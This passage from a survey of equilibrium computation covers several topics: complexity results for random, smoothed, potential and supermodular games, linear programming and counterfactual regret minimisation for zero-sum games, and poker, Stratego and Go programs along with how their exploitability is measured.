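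In a win-lose game, every payoff is 0 or 1. Even with such simple payoffs, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in the worst case. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game in expected polynomial time* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each payoff is 1 with probability p, and gives an algorithm that runs in expected polynomial time for most values of p. The algorithm looks for pure equilibria, then for equilibria with supports of one particular size that depends on p, and finally runs Lemke–Howson.

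- If p is at least 0.977/√n, some cell almost certainly pays both players 1. The probability that no cell does is at most e^(−p²n²), which is small enough to cancel the 2.598ⁿ steps of the fallback.
- If p is at most 0.3849/n, Row almost certainly has an action against which Column always earns 0, and Column has one against which Row always earns 0. These two actions form an equilibrium.
- For most values of p in between, the algorithm looks for cycles of winning replies. In matching pennies, Column answers heads with tails, Row answers tails with tails, Column answers that with heads, and Row answers heads with heads, which closes the cycle. Suppose a cycle contains ℓ actions of each player and has no shortcuts. If both players choose evenly among their actions in the cycle, each action wins with probability 1/ℓ. An action outside the cycle does no better unless it wins against two of the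 opponent's actions in the cycle, so the algorithm looks for cycles where no outside action does.

The problem remains open for two narrow ranges of p and for random games with continuous payoffs. The result for the middle values of p applies only to enormous games, because the proof uses long cycles for p between (log n)⁹/n and about 0.26/n^(2/3), and this range is empty until n exceeds roughly 10⁵⁹. For a game with 1,000 actions, the theorem covers only p below 0.0004 or above 0.031.

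### Adding noise to a hard game

Real games are not tables of independent random numbers. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng's smoothed analysis makes a weaker assumption. It lets an adversary pick any input, then adds a little random noise to every entry. An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if its expected running time is polynomial in the input size and in 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. The simplex method for linear programs takes exponential time on specially built inputs, but Spielman and Teng proved in 2004 that one version of it has polynomial smoothed complexity. The inputs that make it slow are so rare that slightly inaccurate data will almost never match one.

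Lemke–Howson moves from corner to corner much as the simplex method does, so researchers hoped for the same result. In *Computing Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng stated this hope as a conjecture about two-player games with payoffs between −1 and 1 and noise drawn uniformly from −σ to σ, then showed that the conjecture is almost certainly false.

Chen and colleagues show that a fast algorithm for noisy games would also give a fast way to approximate equilibria of the original games. Noise changes the expected payoff of any strategy by at most σ, so in an equilibrium of the noisy game, nobody could gain more than 2σ by switching strategies in the original game. To find an ε-approximate equilibrium, one could add noise of size ε/2 and solve the noisy game. Finding a 1/n^c-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so no algorithm for finding equilibria of two-player games has smoothed complexity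 polynomial in n and 1/σ unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

This argument is weaker when the noise stays at a fixed size, such as 0.01, as the game grows. An approximate equilibrium with fixed regret can be found in quasi-polynomial time, so the argument cannot prove more than a quasi-polynomial lower bound. Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard for some fixed noise level. Chen, Deng and Teng had conjectured that noise of fixed size makes games easy.

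Their construction starts from a small hard game and replaces each cell with a large block of identical cells. If the players spread their probability over many actions, the noise within each block averages out, and the total probabilities of the blocks give an approximate equilibrium of the hard game. But the noise can also create equilibria on one or two actions, as in a random game, and these give no information about the hard game. To prevent this, Boodaghians and colleagues added a random zero-sum game to the payoffs. A cell that is unusually good for Row is then unusually bad for Column, who will switch to another action, so with high probability every equilibrium uses many actions.

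The theorem concerns very large games, because its construction turns a hard game with n^0.01 actions into a noisy one with n actions. Hiding even a ten-action game takes 10¹⁰⁰ actions. These games are also easy to solve approximately. The proof still works when the hard game's payoffs are tiny compared with the zero-sum part, and solving the zero-sum part with a linear program then gives a profile whose regret is about as small as the noise. Even so, the construction helps explain why Lemke–Howson and the support search both failed on covariance games with a correlation of −0.9.

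### What standard test games leave out

Structured test games often have pure equilibria too. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025), in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, examined five GAMUT classes, with up to six players and six actions each. They generated 30 games for each setting and used a short program to find the pure profile with the smallest regret, which took less than two seconds on every game. Only one class, random graphical games, consistently produced games that this search did not solve.

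A theorem in *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games* (Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel, 2011) suggests why that class is different. In a game on a network with random payoffs, if each player has only a few neighbours, the probability that a pure equilibrium exists shrinks exponentially with the number of players. This is because two neighbours may, by chance, face payoffs like those in matching pennies whatever everyone else does. Such a pair has a fixed chance of occurring at each place in the network, and one is enough to rule out a pure equilibrium of the whole game.

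Černý and colleagues compared solvers only on this class of games. The commercial solver Gurobi, using a mixed-integer formulation, finished 19 of 96 games within an hour, and a newer method finished 20. Both had been faster than the classic methods in Gambit in earlier tests. Černý and colleagues' own algorithm solved all 96, so the games were solvable but hard enough to show differences between solvers.

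These tests covered only small games from five classes, so they don't show that all of GAMUT is trivial. But most of the much larger games that Porter and colleagues tested also had pure equilibria, so a high score on GAMUT mostly measures how quickly a program finds pure equilibria.

When a game has no equilibrium with small supports, a search over supports can take even longer than on Savani and von Stengel's games. *Unit Vector Games* (2015) describes games with m rows and 3m columns in which both players must use exactly m actions in equilibrium. With m = 20, a random search needs about 70 billion tests on average.

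### Low-rank and anonymous games

Some kinds of structure make every game in a class easy, even the worst cases. *Games of Fixed Rank*, by Kannan and Theobald, defines the rank of a two-player game as the rank of the sum of the two players' payoff matrices. Zero-sum games have rank 0. In a game of rank 1, the two payoffs in each cell add up to r(a) · c(b), where r(a) depends only on Row's action a and c(b) only on Column's action b. For example, two partners who share a profit equal to the product of their efforts play a rank-1 game, however complicated the sharing rule.

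Rank-1 games have a polynomial-time algorithm because guessing one number turns them into zero-sum games. The algorithm guesses Row's average effort, λ. Column then expects the two players' payoffs to total λ · c(b) if he plays action b, and his own payoff is that total minus Row's. Subtracting λ · c(b) from Row's payoffs makes the game zero-sum, and it doesn't change her choices because she does not control b. A linear program solves this game and gives Row's actual average effort. The algorithm raises its guess if the actual effort is above λ and lowers it if the effort is below, so repeatedly halving the search range finds a λ that matches.

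For a game of rank k, the program would have to guess k numbers at once, and repeatedly halving the search range no longer works. Collevecchio and colleagues list games of constant rank 3 or higher as PPAD-hard. Rank therefore explains little about most practical games, whose payoffs rarely fit such a narrow form.

In an anonymous game, each player's payoff depends on their own action and on how many others choose each action, not on who those others are. Commuters choosing between routes play such a game, even if they value time differently. With 100 commuters and three routes, each commuter's payoff table has about 15,000 entries. For a fixed number of actions, algorithms can find approximate equilibria with error n^(−a) in polynomial time for any a below 1, where n is the number of players. One commuter has little influence on the distribution of a large crowd, so an algorithm does not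 need to track every individual's strategy precisely.

More accurate equilibria do require information about individual players. Suppose two commuters each take the bridge half the time, or one always takes it and the other never does. The average number on the bridge is 1 in both cases, but the probability that both are there is 1/4 in the first and 0 in the second. A payoff that depends on exactly two people being there can therefore differ between the cases. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* uses such payoffs to show that, assuming PPAD-ETH, reaching error 1/n already takes more than polynomial time in n-player games with three actions. With 1,000 commuters, that error is a thousandth of the payoff range, and few planners would need more accuracy than that.

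### Potential games, where better replies must stop

Some games have a potential, a single function Φ of everyone's actions that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who switches alone. Such a game always has a pure equilibrium:

1. Whenever a player switches to an action that pays more, Φ rises by the player's gain.
2. There are finitely many combinations of actions, so Φ cannot rise forever.
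3. When the switching stops, no player has a better action, so the combination is an equilibrium.

The best-known examples are congestion games. Suppose that each driver's travel time is 10 minutes times the number of cars on road A, or 15 minutes times the number of cars on road B. Robert Rosenthal's potential (1973) adds up, for each road, the times that drivers would face if they arrived one by one. When a driver switches to a faster road, the potential falls by the time saved. With five cars on A, it is 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150. A driver who moves to B cuts their time from 50 minutes to 15, and the potential falls by 35, to 115. The next driver to move saves 10 minutes, and the potential falls to 105. No driver can then save time by moving, so three cars on A and two on B is an equilibrium.

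If the whole payoff table is available, a program can find a pure equilibrium by picking the cell with the highest potential. Road networks have too many combinations of routes to list. Letting players switch to better routes one at a time may also take exponentially many moves, because each move may improve the potential only slightly. The class PLS (polynomial local search) covers problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, where a program can quickly evaluate a solution and look for a better neighbour. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium of a network congestion game is PLS-complete.

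Accepting a small regret makes many games easier to solve. In a network coordination game, each link pays its two players the same amount, between 0 and 1. The potential is the sum of these payments, so it cannot exceed the number of links. Each move raises the potential by the amount the moving player gains. If players only move when they gain at least 0.01, a network with 1,000 links therefore settles after at most 100,000 moves. At that point, no player can gain 0.01 or more by changing strategy alone.

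Finding an exact equilibrium is probably still hard in the worst case, even if mixed equilibria count. This problem belongs to both PPAD and PLS, and in 2022 Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved that the problems in both classes make up exactly the class CLS (continuous local search). In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026), Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved that finding any equilibrium is CLS-complete in network coordination games with two actions per player, and in network congestion games even when travel times are proportional to traffic, as in the example. CLS-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness because CLS is a smaller class, but cryptography also provides evidence that CLS contains hard problems.

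The proof starts from a known CLS-complete problem, finding a point where no small change to a variable improves a polynomial that contains squares such as z². The potential of a coordination game has no squares, because it only multiplies the probabilities of different players. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore replaced z² with xy, where x and y are two copies of z. Every coordination game has pure equilibria, which may not correspond to solutions of the original problem, so their game also contains a discrete search problem. In every equilibrium, either the copies agree and give a solution to the original problem, or the players solve the discrete problem, which also gives one.

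Mixed equilibria of potential games can also be very hard to locate precisely. According to *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025), even three-player games may require doubly exponentially small precision to guarantee being close to an equilibrium.

### Supermodular games and Tarski fixed points

In a supermodular game, a player's best response rises when the others' actions rise. Pricing often works this way, because a firm gains by charging more when its competitors do. Tarski's 1955 theorem states that a function that preserves order has a fixed point, and a fixed point of the firms' best responses is a pure equilibrium. An algorithm can find one by starting all firms at the lowest price and repeatedly moving them to their best responses. Prices only rise, so with ten firms and 1,000 possible prices the process stops after at most 10,000 increases.

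This is slow if the number of possible prices is extremely large. Even then, nested binary searches solve the problem in polynomial time for a fixed number of firms. The case where the numbers of firms and prices are both large was open. Etessami and others had shown that the general Tarski problem, where a circuit describes the function, is equivalent to finding a pure equilibrium of a supermodular game. They had also shown that several long-studied games on graphs reduce to the Tarski problem, so a fast algorithm for it would have solved those games quickly too.

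In November 2026 Batziou and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the Tarski problem if any of several cryptographic assumptions holds. The strongest assumptions imply that solving an instance of M bits takes about M^(log M) steps. Their proof embeds a long computation in nested binary searches, each of which looks for checkpoints along the computation and adds dimensions to the Tarski problem. ChatGPT 6-Astra found the first version of the reduction, which was very complex, and Batziou and colleagues then simplified it.

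### How much each explanation covers

Small supports account for most of the success on two-player payoff tables. The support search was fast on most GAMUT classes because those games tended to have equilibria with small supports, and it failed when the two players' payoffs were strongly opposed because such equilibria were less common. Random payoffs are only one source of small supports. A table with a potential or rising best responses also has a pure equilibrium, which a program can find in one pass over the cells.

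For games too large to write out as a payoff table, structure is the better explanation, but mainly when an approximate equilibrium is enough. For example, drivers who ignore gains of a few seconds may quickly reach an approximate equilibrium in a road network where computing an exact one is CLS-complete. Smoothed analysis explains the simplex method's success but almost nothing here, because small random changes to the payoffs do not make the worst games easy.

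Neither explanation covers two-player games with strongly but not perfectly opposed payoffs, where equilibria tend to use many actions. Before relying on benchmark results, a user with a new game can check it for pure equilibria and compute the correlation between the players' payoffs. If there is no pure equilibrium and the correlation is near −0.9, good results on most GAMUT classes are weak evidence of how well a solver will perform.

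## Two-player zero-sum games: from linear programming to self-play

Many solvers fail on games with strongly opposed payoffs, but when the payoffs are exactly opposed, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Each player's equilibrium strategy then also guarantees a minimum expected payoff against any opponent. Some of these games are still too large for linear-programming packages. Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 10¹⁸ positions, and the methods that eventually solved it use repeated self-play.

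### The linear program and its guarantee

Let u(a, b) be Row's payoff, so that Column gets −u(a, b). Suppose Row must announce her mixed strategy p before Column moves. Column will answer with the action that leaves her the least, so her best announcement maximises

min_b Σₐ p(a) · u(a, b).

A minimum is not a linear function, but Row can remove it by adding a variable v and requiring that no action of Column's pushes her payoff below v:

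maximise v, subject to
- Σₐ p(a) · u(a, b) ≥ v for every action b of Column
- Σₐ p(a) = 1 and p(a) ≥ 0 for every action a of Row.

If Column has to announce first, he looks for the strategy q and the smallest number w such that no action of Row's earns more than w against q. John von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) states that the largest v equals the smallest w, and this common number is called the value of the game. Announcing first therefore does not put a player at a disadvantage.

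The two solutions together form an equilibrium. Row gets at least v by playing p, whatever Column does, and Column holds her to at most v by playing q, whatever she does. She therefore gets exactly v when both play these strategies, and neither can gain by switching.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game on average against any opponent, including one who follows a different equilibrium or knows the strategy in advance. Chicken has no such guarantee, since daring is part of an equilibrium but earns 0 against another driver who dares. An equilibrium strategy may still fail to exploit a weak opponent. For example, playing rock, paper and scissors equally often only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

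### A program the size of the game tree

In a small poker game, each player puts one chip in the pot. Row draws an ace or a queen with equal probability, and Column always holds a king. Row looks at her card and either checks, in which case the higher card takes the pot, or bets one more chip. If she bets, Column, who can't see her card, either folds or adds a chip to call. With an ace, Row wins 1 chip if she checks or Column folds, and 2 if he calls. With a queen, she loses 1 if she checks and 2 if he calls, but wins 1 if he folds.

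Row has two information sets, one for each card. In real poker a player has far too many complete plans to list. Giving a probability for each move at each information set is shorter, but it doesn't fit into a linear program when a player moves more than once, because that requires multiplying the probabilities of successive moves, and a product of two variables is not linear. For example, a player who bets in one round with probability 0.5 and bets again in the next with probability 0.4 does both with probability 0.2.

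The sequence form, which Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed in the 1990s, uses the product of a player's move probabilities as the variable. Each sequence of a player's own moves gets a weight, here 0.5 for "bet" and 0.2 for "bet, bet". At every information set, the weights of the continuing sequences must add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there, so "bet, check" has weight 0.3. Dividing 0.2 by 0.5 recovers the probability 0.4. A player with 20 information sets and two choices at each needs 41 weights, including a weight of 1 for the start, instead of one for each of about a million plans. The method assumes that players never forget what they knew or did earlier.

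The expected payoff is the sum, over all endings of the game, of the product of Row's weight, Column's weight, the probability of the cards and the payoff. This sum is linear in each player's weights, as with a payoff table, so the same derivation gives a linear program. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) writes out the program. The program has one variable for each of Row's sequences and one for each of Column's information sets, so its size grows in proportion to the tree, not exponentially.

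In the tiny game, let x be the probability that Row bets an ace and y the probability that she bets a queen. Let v be what she earns from the hands in which she bets. The hands in which she checks bring her ½(1 − x) − ½(1 − y), so she solves

maximise ½(y − x) + v, subject to
- v ≤ x − y (Column calls)
- v ≤ ½(x + y) (Column folds)
- x and y between 0 and 1.

The solution is x = 1, y = 1/3 and v = 2/3. Row always bets with an ace and bluffs with a queen one time in three, which earns her 1/3 of a chip per hand. In the solution to Column's program, he calls two bets in three.

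For large games, even a program of this size is impractical to solve. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues report in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* that the simplified poker games researchers solved this way had around 10⁷ positions, while limit hold'em has nearly 10¹⁸.

### Learning by repeated play

A program can also solve the game gradually by simulating two players who play it repeatedly and adjust their strategies. George Brown's fictitious play (1951) is the oldest such method. In each round, each player chooses a best response to the average of the other's past strategies. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games, though convergence may be slow.

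Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, adjusts more gently. Each player keeps a running total R(a) for every action a, which records how much more the player would have earned by always choosing a than by playing as they did. After each round, the rule, as *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) gives it, is

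R(a) ← R(a) + u(a, opponent's strategy) − u(own strategy, opponent's strategy)

next probability of a = max(R(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R(b), 0).

If no total is positive, the player chooses all actions equally often.

If both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, they make the same adjustments, so their strategies stay identical and each earns 0 in every round. Each action's total therefore changes by what that action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy.

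| Round | Probability of rock, paper, scissors | Totals for rock, paper, scissors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | −2, 1/2, 3/2 |
| 5 | 0, 1/4, 3/4 | −3/2, −1/4, 7/4 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | −1/2, −5/4, 7/4 |
| 7 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, −9/4, 7/4 |

In round 8 rock returns with probability 2/9. The players move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, but the average of their strategies gets closer to the equilibrium. Over the first four rounds the average is 0.25 rock, 0.625 paper and 0.125 scissors, and an opponent playing scissors would win 0.375 a round against it. Over seven rounds the average is about 0.14, 0.39 and 0.46, and scissors would win 0.25 a round. These winnings equal the largest total divided by the number of rounds (1.5/4 and 1.75/7).

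In every two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. Suppose that Row earned g per round on average and that neither player's average regret exceeds ε. Then no single action would have earned Row more than g + ε per round, so no action earns more than that against Column's average strategy. By the same argument, Row's average strategy earns her at least g − ε against every action of Column's. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by switching strategy while the other keeps the average one. This argument relies on one player's gains being the other's losses, and in general-sum games the same learning rules lead to a weaker kind of equilibrium.

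### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Running regret matching on complete plans would need a total for each of the exponentially many plans. In 2007 Zinkevich and colleagues showed how to run it separately at every information set instead. Their algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), works as follows:

1. Every action a at every information set I gets a total R(I, a) of 0, so the first strategy chooses all actions equally often.
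2. CFR walks through the game tree and computes what each action is worth under the current strategies, v(I, a) = Σ_h π₋ᵢ(h) · uᵢ(h, a). Here h runs over the positions in I, π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent's moves allow h to occur, and uᵢ(h, a) is the expected payoff of player i from taking action a at h.
3. It adds the regret to the total: R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + v(I, a) − Σ_b σ(I, b) · v(I, b), where σ(I, b) is the current probability of b at I.
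4. Regret matching turns the totals at I into the next strategy at I.
5. After T iterations, CFR returns the average strategy. Each iteration's strategy at I counts in proportion to the probability that the player's own moves led to I.

The value is "counterfactual" because π₋ᵢ(h) leaves out the player's own moves, as if the player had been trying to reach I. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that updates therefore continue at information sets the player rarely visits.

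In the tiny poker game, consider Row's queen. In the first iteration Column calls half the time, so betting is worth −½ on average and checking −1. Multiplying by the probability of a queen, ½, gives −1/4 and −1/2, and Row's current even mixture is worth −3/8. Subtracting the mixture's value from each action's value gives running totals of 1/8 for betting and −1/8 for checking, so Row bets every queen in the second iteration. Column's calculation favours calling, so he calls every bet. Betting a queen then loses 2 and checking loses 1, which changes Row's totals to 1/8 and 3/8. In the third iteration she bets a quarter of her queens, compared with a third at equilibrium.

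Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the player's information sets. This gives the bound

average regret ≤ Δ · |Iᵢ| · √A / √T,

where Δ is the range of payoffs, |Iᵢ| the number of the player's information sets and A the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations.

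For its main experiment, "Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information" simplified limit hold'em by sorting similar card sequences into ten groups in each betting round. This cut the game from 9.17 × 10¹⁷ positions and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets to 1.65 × 10¹² positions and 5.73 × 10⁷ information sets. The algorithm also sampled the cards in each iteration, so each iteration visited only 18,496 positions. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors.

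Zinkevich and colleagues measured the result by its exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent can win beyond the value of the game. Within the simplified game it was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. If the information sets are split evenly between the players, the general bound on average regret after that many iterations is more than a thousand times the payoff range, so it guarantees nothing. They also give a tighter bound for poker, but the gap between the general theorem and the measurement is typical of CFR.

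### Faster in practice than in theory

*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) lists three changes that Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ (2014) makes to counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). CFR+ resets negative cumulative regrets to zero after every iteration, gives iteration t a weight of t in the average strategy, and updates the players in turn instead of simultaneously.

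Without resetting, an action with a large negative total needs many good rounds before the player tries it again. In the rock-paper-scissors example, rock's total fell to −2 and the players did not play rock again until round 8. With resetting as the only change, they reach the same mixture of 2/9 rock and 7/9 scissors in round 5.

The worst-case bound on the error of CFR+ after T iterations is still of order 1/√T, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports an error of about 1/T in practice. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.001 takes a thousand iterations at the practical rate and a million at the guaranteed one.

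Discounted CFR, a later variant by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, multiplies accumulated positive regrets by tᵅ/(tᵅ + 1) and negative ones by tᵝ/(tᵝ + 1) in each iteration t, so that early mistakes count for less. Another later variant, predictive CFR+ by Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Sandholm, uses the latest regrets to predict the next ones and adjusts its strategy before observing them. According to *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026), predictive CFR+ tends to perform best in most applications.

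Theory is slowly catching up with practice. According to *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026), Farina and others found that the learning rules behind CFR+ and its predictive version are unstable in some games, and obtained better guarantees for smoothed versions that need tuning. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) gives the first version of CFR whose total regret stays below a constant, so its average regret after T iterations falls like 1/T. The theorem applies only to games with an equilibrium in which play reaches every decision point with positive probability. A game can fail this condition if some moves are so bad that nobody makes them in equilibrium.

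### Poker programs

In 2015 Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Tammelin used CFR+ to solve the full two-player game of limit hold'em, without grouping cards. Their program, Cepheus, ran 1,579 iterations on 4,800 processor cores in about 68 days, or 900 core-years. Its final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. Bowling and colleagues called the game essentially solved, because a person who played 12 hours a day for 70 years could not be confident of having an edge over the program.

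Two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has roughly 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so no program can store a total for each. The first two programs to beat professionals at it therefore compute much of their strategy during play.

DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, re-solves the part of the game ahead at every decision. It searches only a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth at the cut-off. In late 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. Eleven of them finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of those eleven by a statistically significant margin.

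Brown and Sandholm's Libratus computed a strategy for a simplified game in advance and refined it during play by solving the later part of each hand in more detail. Overnight, it computed responses to opponents' bet sizes that the simplified game had left out. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists and won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts how the later program ReBeL combined learning with search. *Learning to Play* (2026) also describes the move to six-player games with Pluribus.

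### Games too large to tabulate

For still larger games, a neural network can replace the table. It takes in what a player can see, returns a probability for each move, and learns by playing against itself. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) explains why plain self-play is risky when information is hidden. The strategies can cycle, as in the table above, and a network that ends up always playing rock is as exploitable as possible. Regret matching solves this by averaging strategies, but averaging those of thousands of successive networks is hard.

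Researchers first adapted the older algorithms. Neural fictitious self-play trains one network to approximate a best response and another to imitate the average of past play. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) build on the double-oracle method, which works on a small set of strategies and adds to it:

- Suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins the set.
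- The equilibrium of the game restricted to rock and paper is for both to play paper. The best response to that is scissors, so scissors joins the set.
- The equilibrium of the game with all three is the even mixture, to which no strategy is a better response, so the method stops.

In PSRO, each best response is a newly trained network, and a payoff table records how the networks perform against each other. The method works well if a few networks cover the important ways of playing. But each new network requires a full training run, and the double-oracle method can need exponentially many rounds in game trees.

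Another approach changes the learning rule so that the players' strategies stop cycling. DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) used it for Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. Training penalises the network for moving away from a reference strategy, which makes play converge to a fixed point. That point becomes the next reference, and repeating the process leads towards an equilibrium. DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an online Stratego platform, without searching ahead during play.

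A simpler rule with the same idea is magnetic mirror descent. At each decision, the new strategy π maximises

E[q(A)] − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ).

Here q(A) is the estimated value of the chosen action, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The term with α keeps the strategy close to a reference ρ, such as the even mixture, and the term with η limits how far it can move from the current strategy πₜ in one step. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that standard policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of moves that turned out well, have parts that serve the same three purposes. PPO, the most popular of these methods, had usually been a weak baseline in this literature, and Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had tuned it badly.

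To test this, they wrote fast code that computes exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets each: liar's dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They tested each of seven algorithms with 50 settings per game, then reran the best five settings with new random seeds, for 7,000 training runs in total. The three generic policy-gradient methods did best and were about equal. The method based on CFR was never competitive, and PSRO rarely was. Neural fictitious self-play and a method modelled on DeepNash's sometimes came close.

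Rudolph and colleagues don't consider the question settled. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one version of each older approach, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with longer training. Because they tuned the older methods themselves and expected them to lose, they published every run.

Later results in much larger games suggest the same. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for a real-time strategy game with hidden territory, using plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four GPUs. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

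*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that cost a few thousand dollars to build and plays far better than the best humans. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 in a match against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, according to the team's online archive. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

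Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) quotes an account of how Ataraxos works. It learned from 163 million games against itself, making large changes to its strategy early in training and small ones later, which prevents the circling. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces from how they have moved. Before each move, the program samples plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves in each and picks the move that does best. Training took 16 GPUs for a week and four more for four days, while the Ataraxos team estimated that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

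Search has also succeeded in Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for the game.

### Testing a strategy against its worst opponent

Beating champions is not the same as being close to an equilibrium. In games with hidden information, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so a good record against one set of opponents may not carry over to the next. Exploitability avoids this problem. If J(π₁, π₂) is the first player's expected payoff, Rudolph and colleagues define it for a pair of strategies as

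½ · [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)],

where the maximum and minimum run over all possible strategies π₁′ and π₂′. This is what a perfect opponent would win on average when playing each side half the time.

The computation needs one walk through the game tree for each player, which is too slow for limit hold'em. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) point out in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that visiting its 9.17 × 10¹⁷ positions would take ten years at three billion a second. They instead walked through the game's public states, each defined by what an observer who sees no private cards would know. At each one, the opponent's probabilities are the same whichever of 1,326 possible hands the responding player holds, so the program looks them up once instead of 1,326 times. They estimated that this alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

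Johanson and colleagues then measured the exploitability of more than three dozen poker strategies. Solving a more detailed simplification of the game usually gave a strategy that was less exploitable in the real game, although this is not guaranteed. Less exploitable strategies did not always do better in tournaments, since a strategy that loses little to a perfect opponent may also win little from weak ones.

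Where exploitability cannot be calculated exactly, researchers often measure it in small games and hope that the result carries over. *Student of Games* (2021) reports that its program's exploitability fell with more training and more search in Leduc poker and a small version of the board game Scotland Yard. Rudolph and colleagues consider very small games like Leduc a poor guide, because a program sees the same few hundred situations repeatedly and can learn precise probabilities for each, whereas in a large game it must play well in situations it has never seen.

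The other option is to train an adversary solely to beat one fixed strategy. Exploitability is the most that any opponent can win against that strategy, so the adversary's winnings are a lower bound on it. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Bowling used a simple search-based opponent of this kind against strong no-limit poker programs. It won more than 3 big blinds per hand from some of them, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

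The best-known example of such an attack comes from Go, even though Go has no hidden information. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, and reported in 2022 and 2023 that the adversary won more than 97% of its games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours, KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

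The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. In its most successful attack, it lets KataGo surround some of its stones with a ring-shaped group and then slowly encircles the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs, and a good human player could learn it and win without a computer's help. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes Go positions of this kind, which defeat a strong program but lose to relative beginners. Even after KataGo was trained against the attack, further-trained adversaries could still beat it.

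A failed attempt to exploit a strategy proves much less than a successful one, because a better adversary might succeed. Ataraxos played a fixed strategy throughout its match, so Niemeijer could search for weaknesses over all 20 games. He won only once, which gives no lower bound above zero on its exploitability. But 20 games is a short search for one person, and KataGo had also looked unbeatable until a program was trained to beat it.

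## Correlated equilibria and other easier targets

In general-sum games, self-play leads to kinds of equilibrium that are weaker than Nash's and easier to compute. The best known is the correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. It does not require the players' choices to be independent.

### Recommendations worth following

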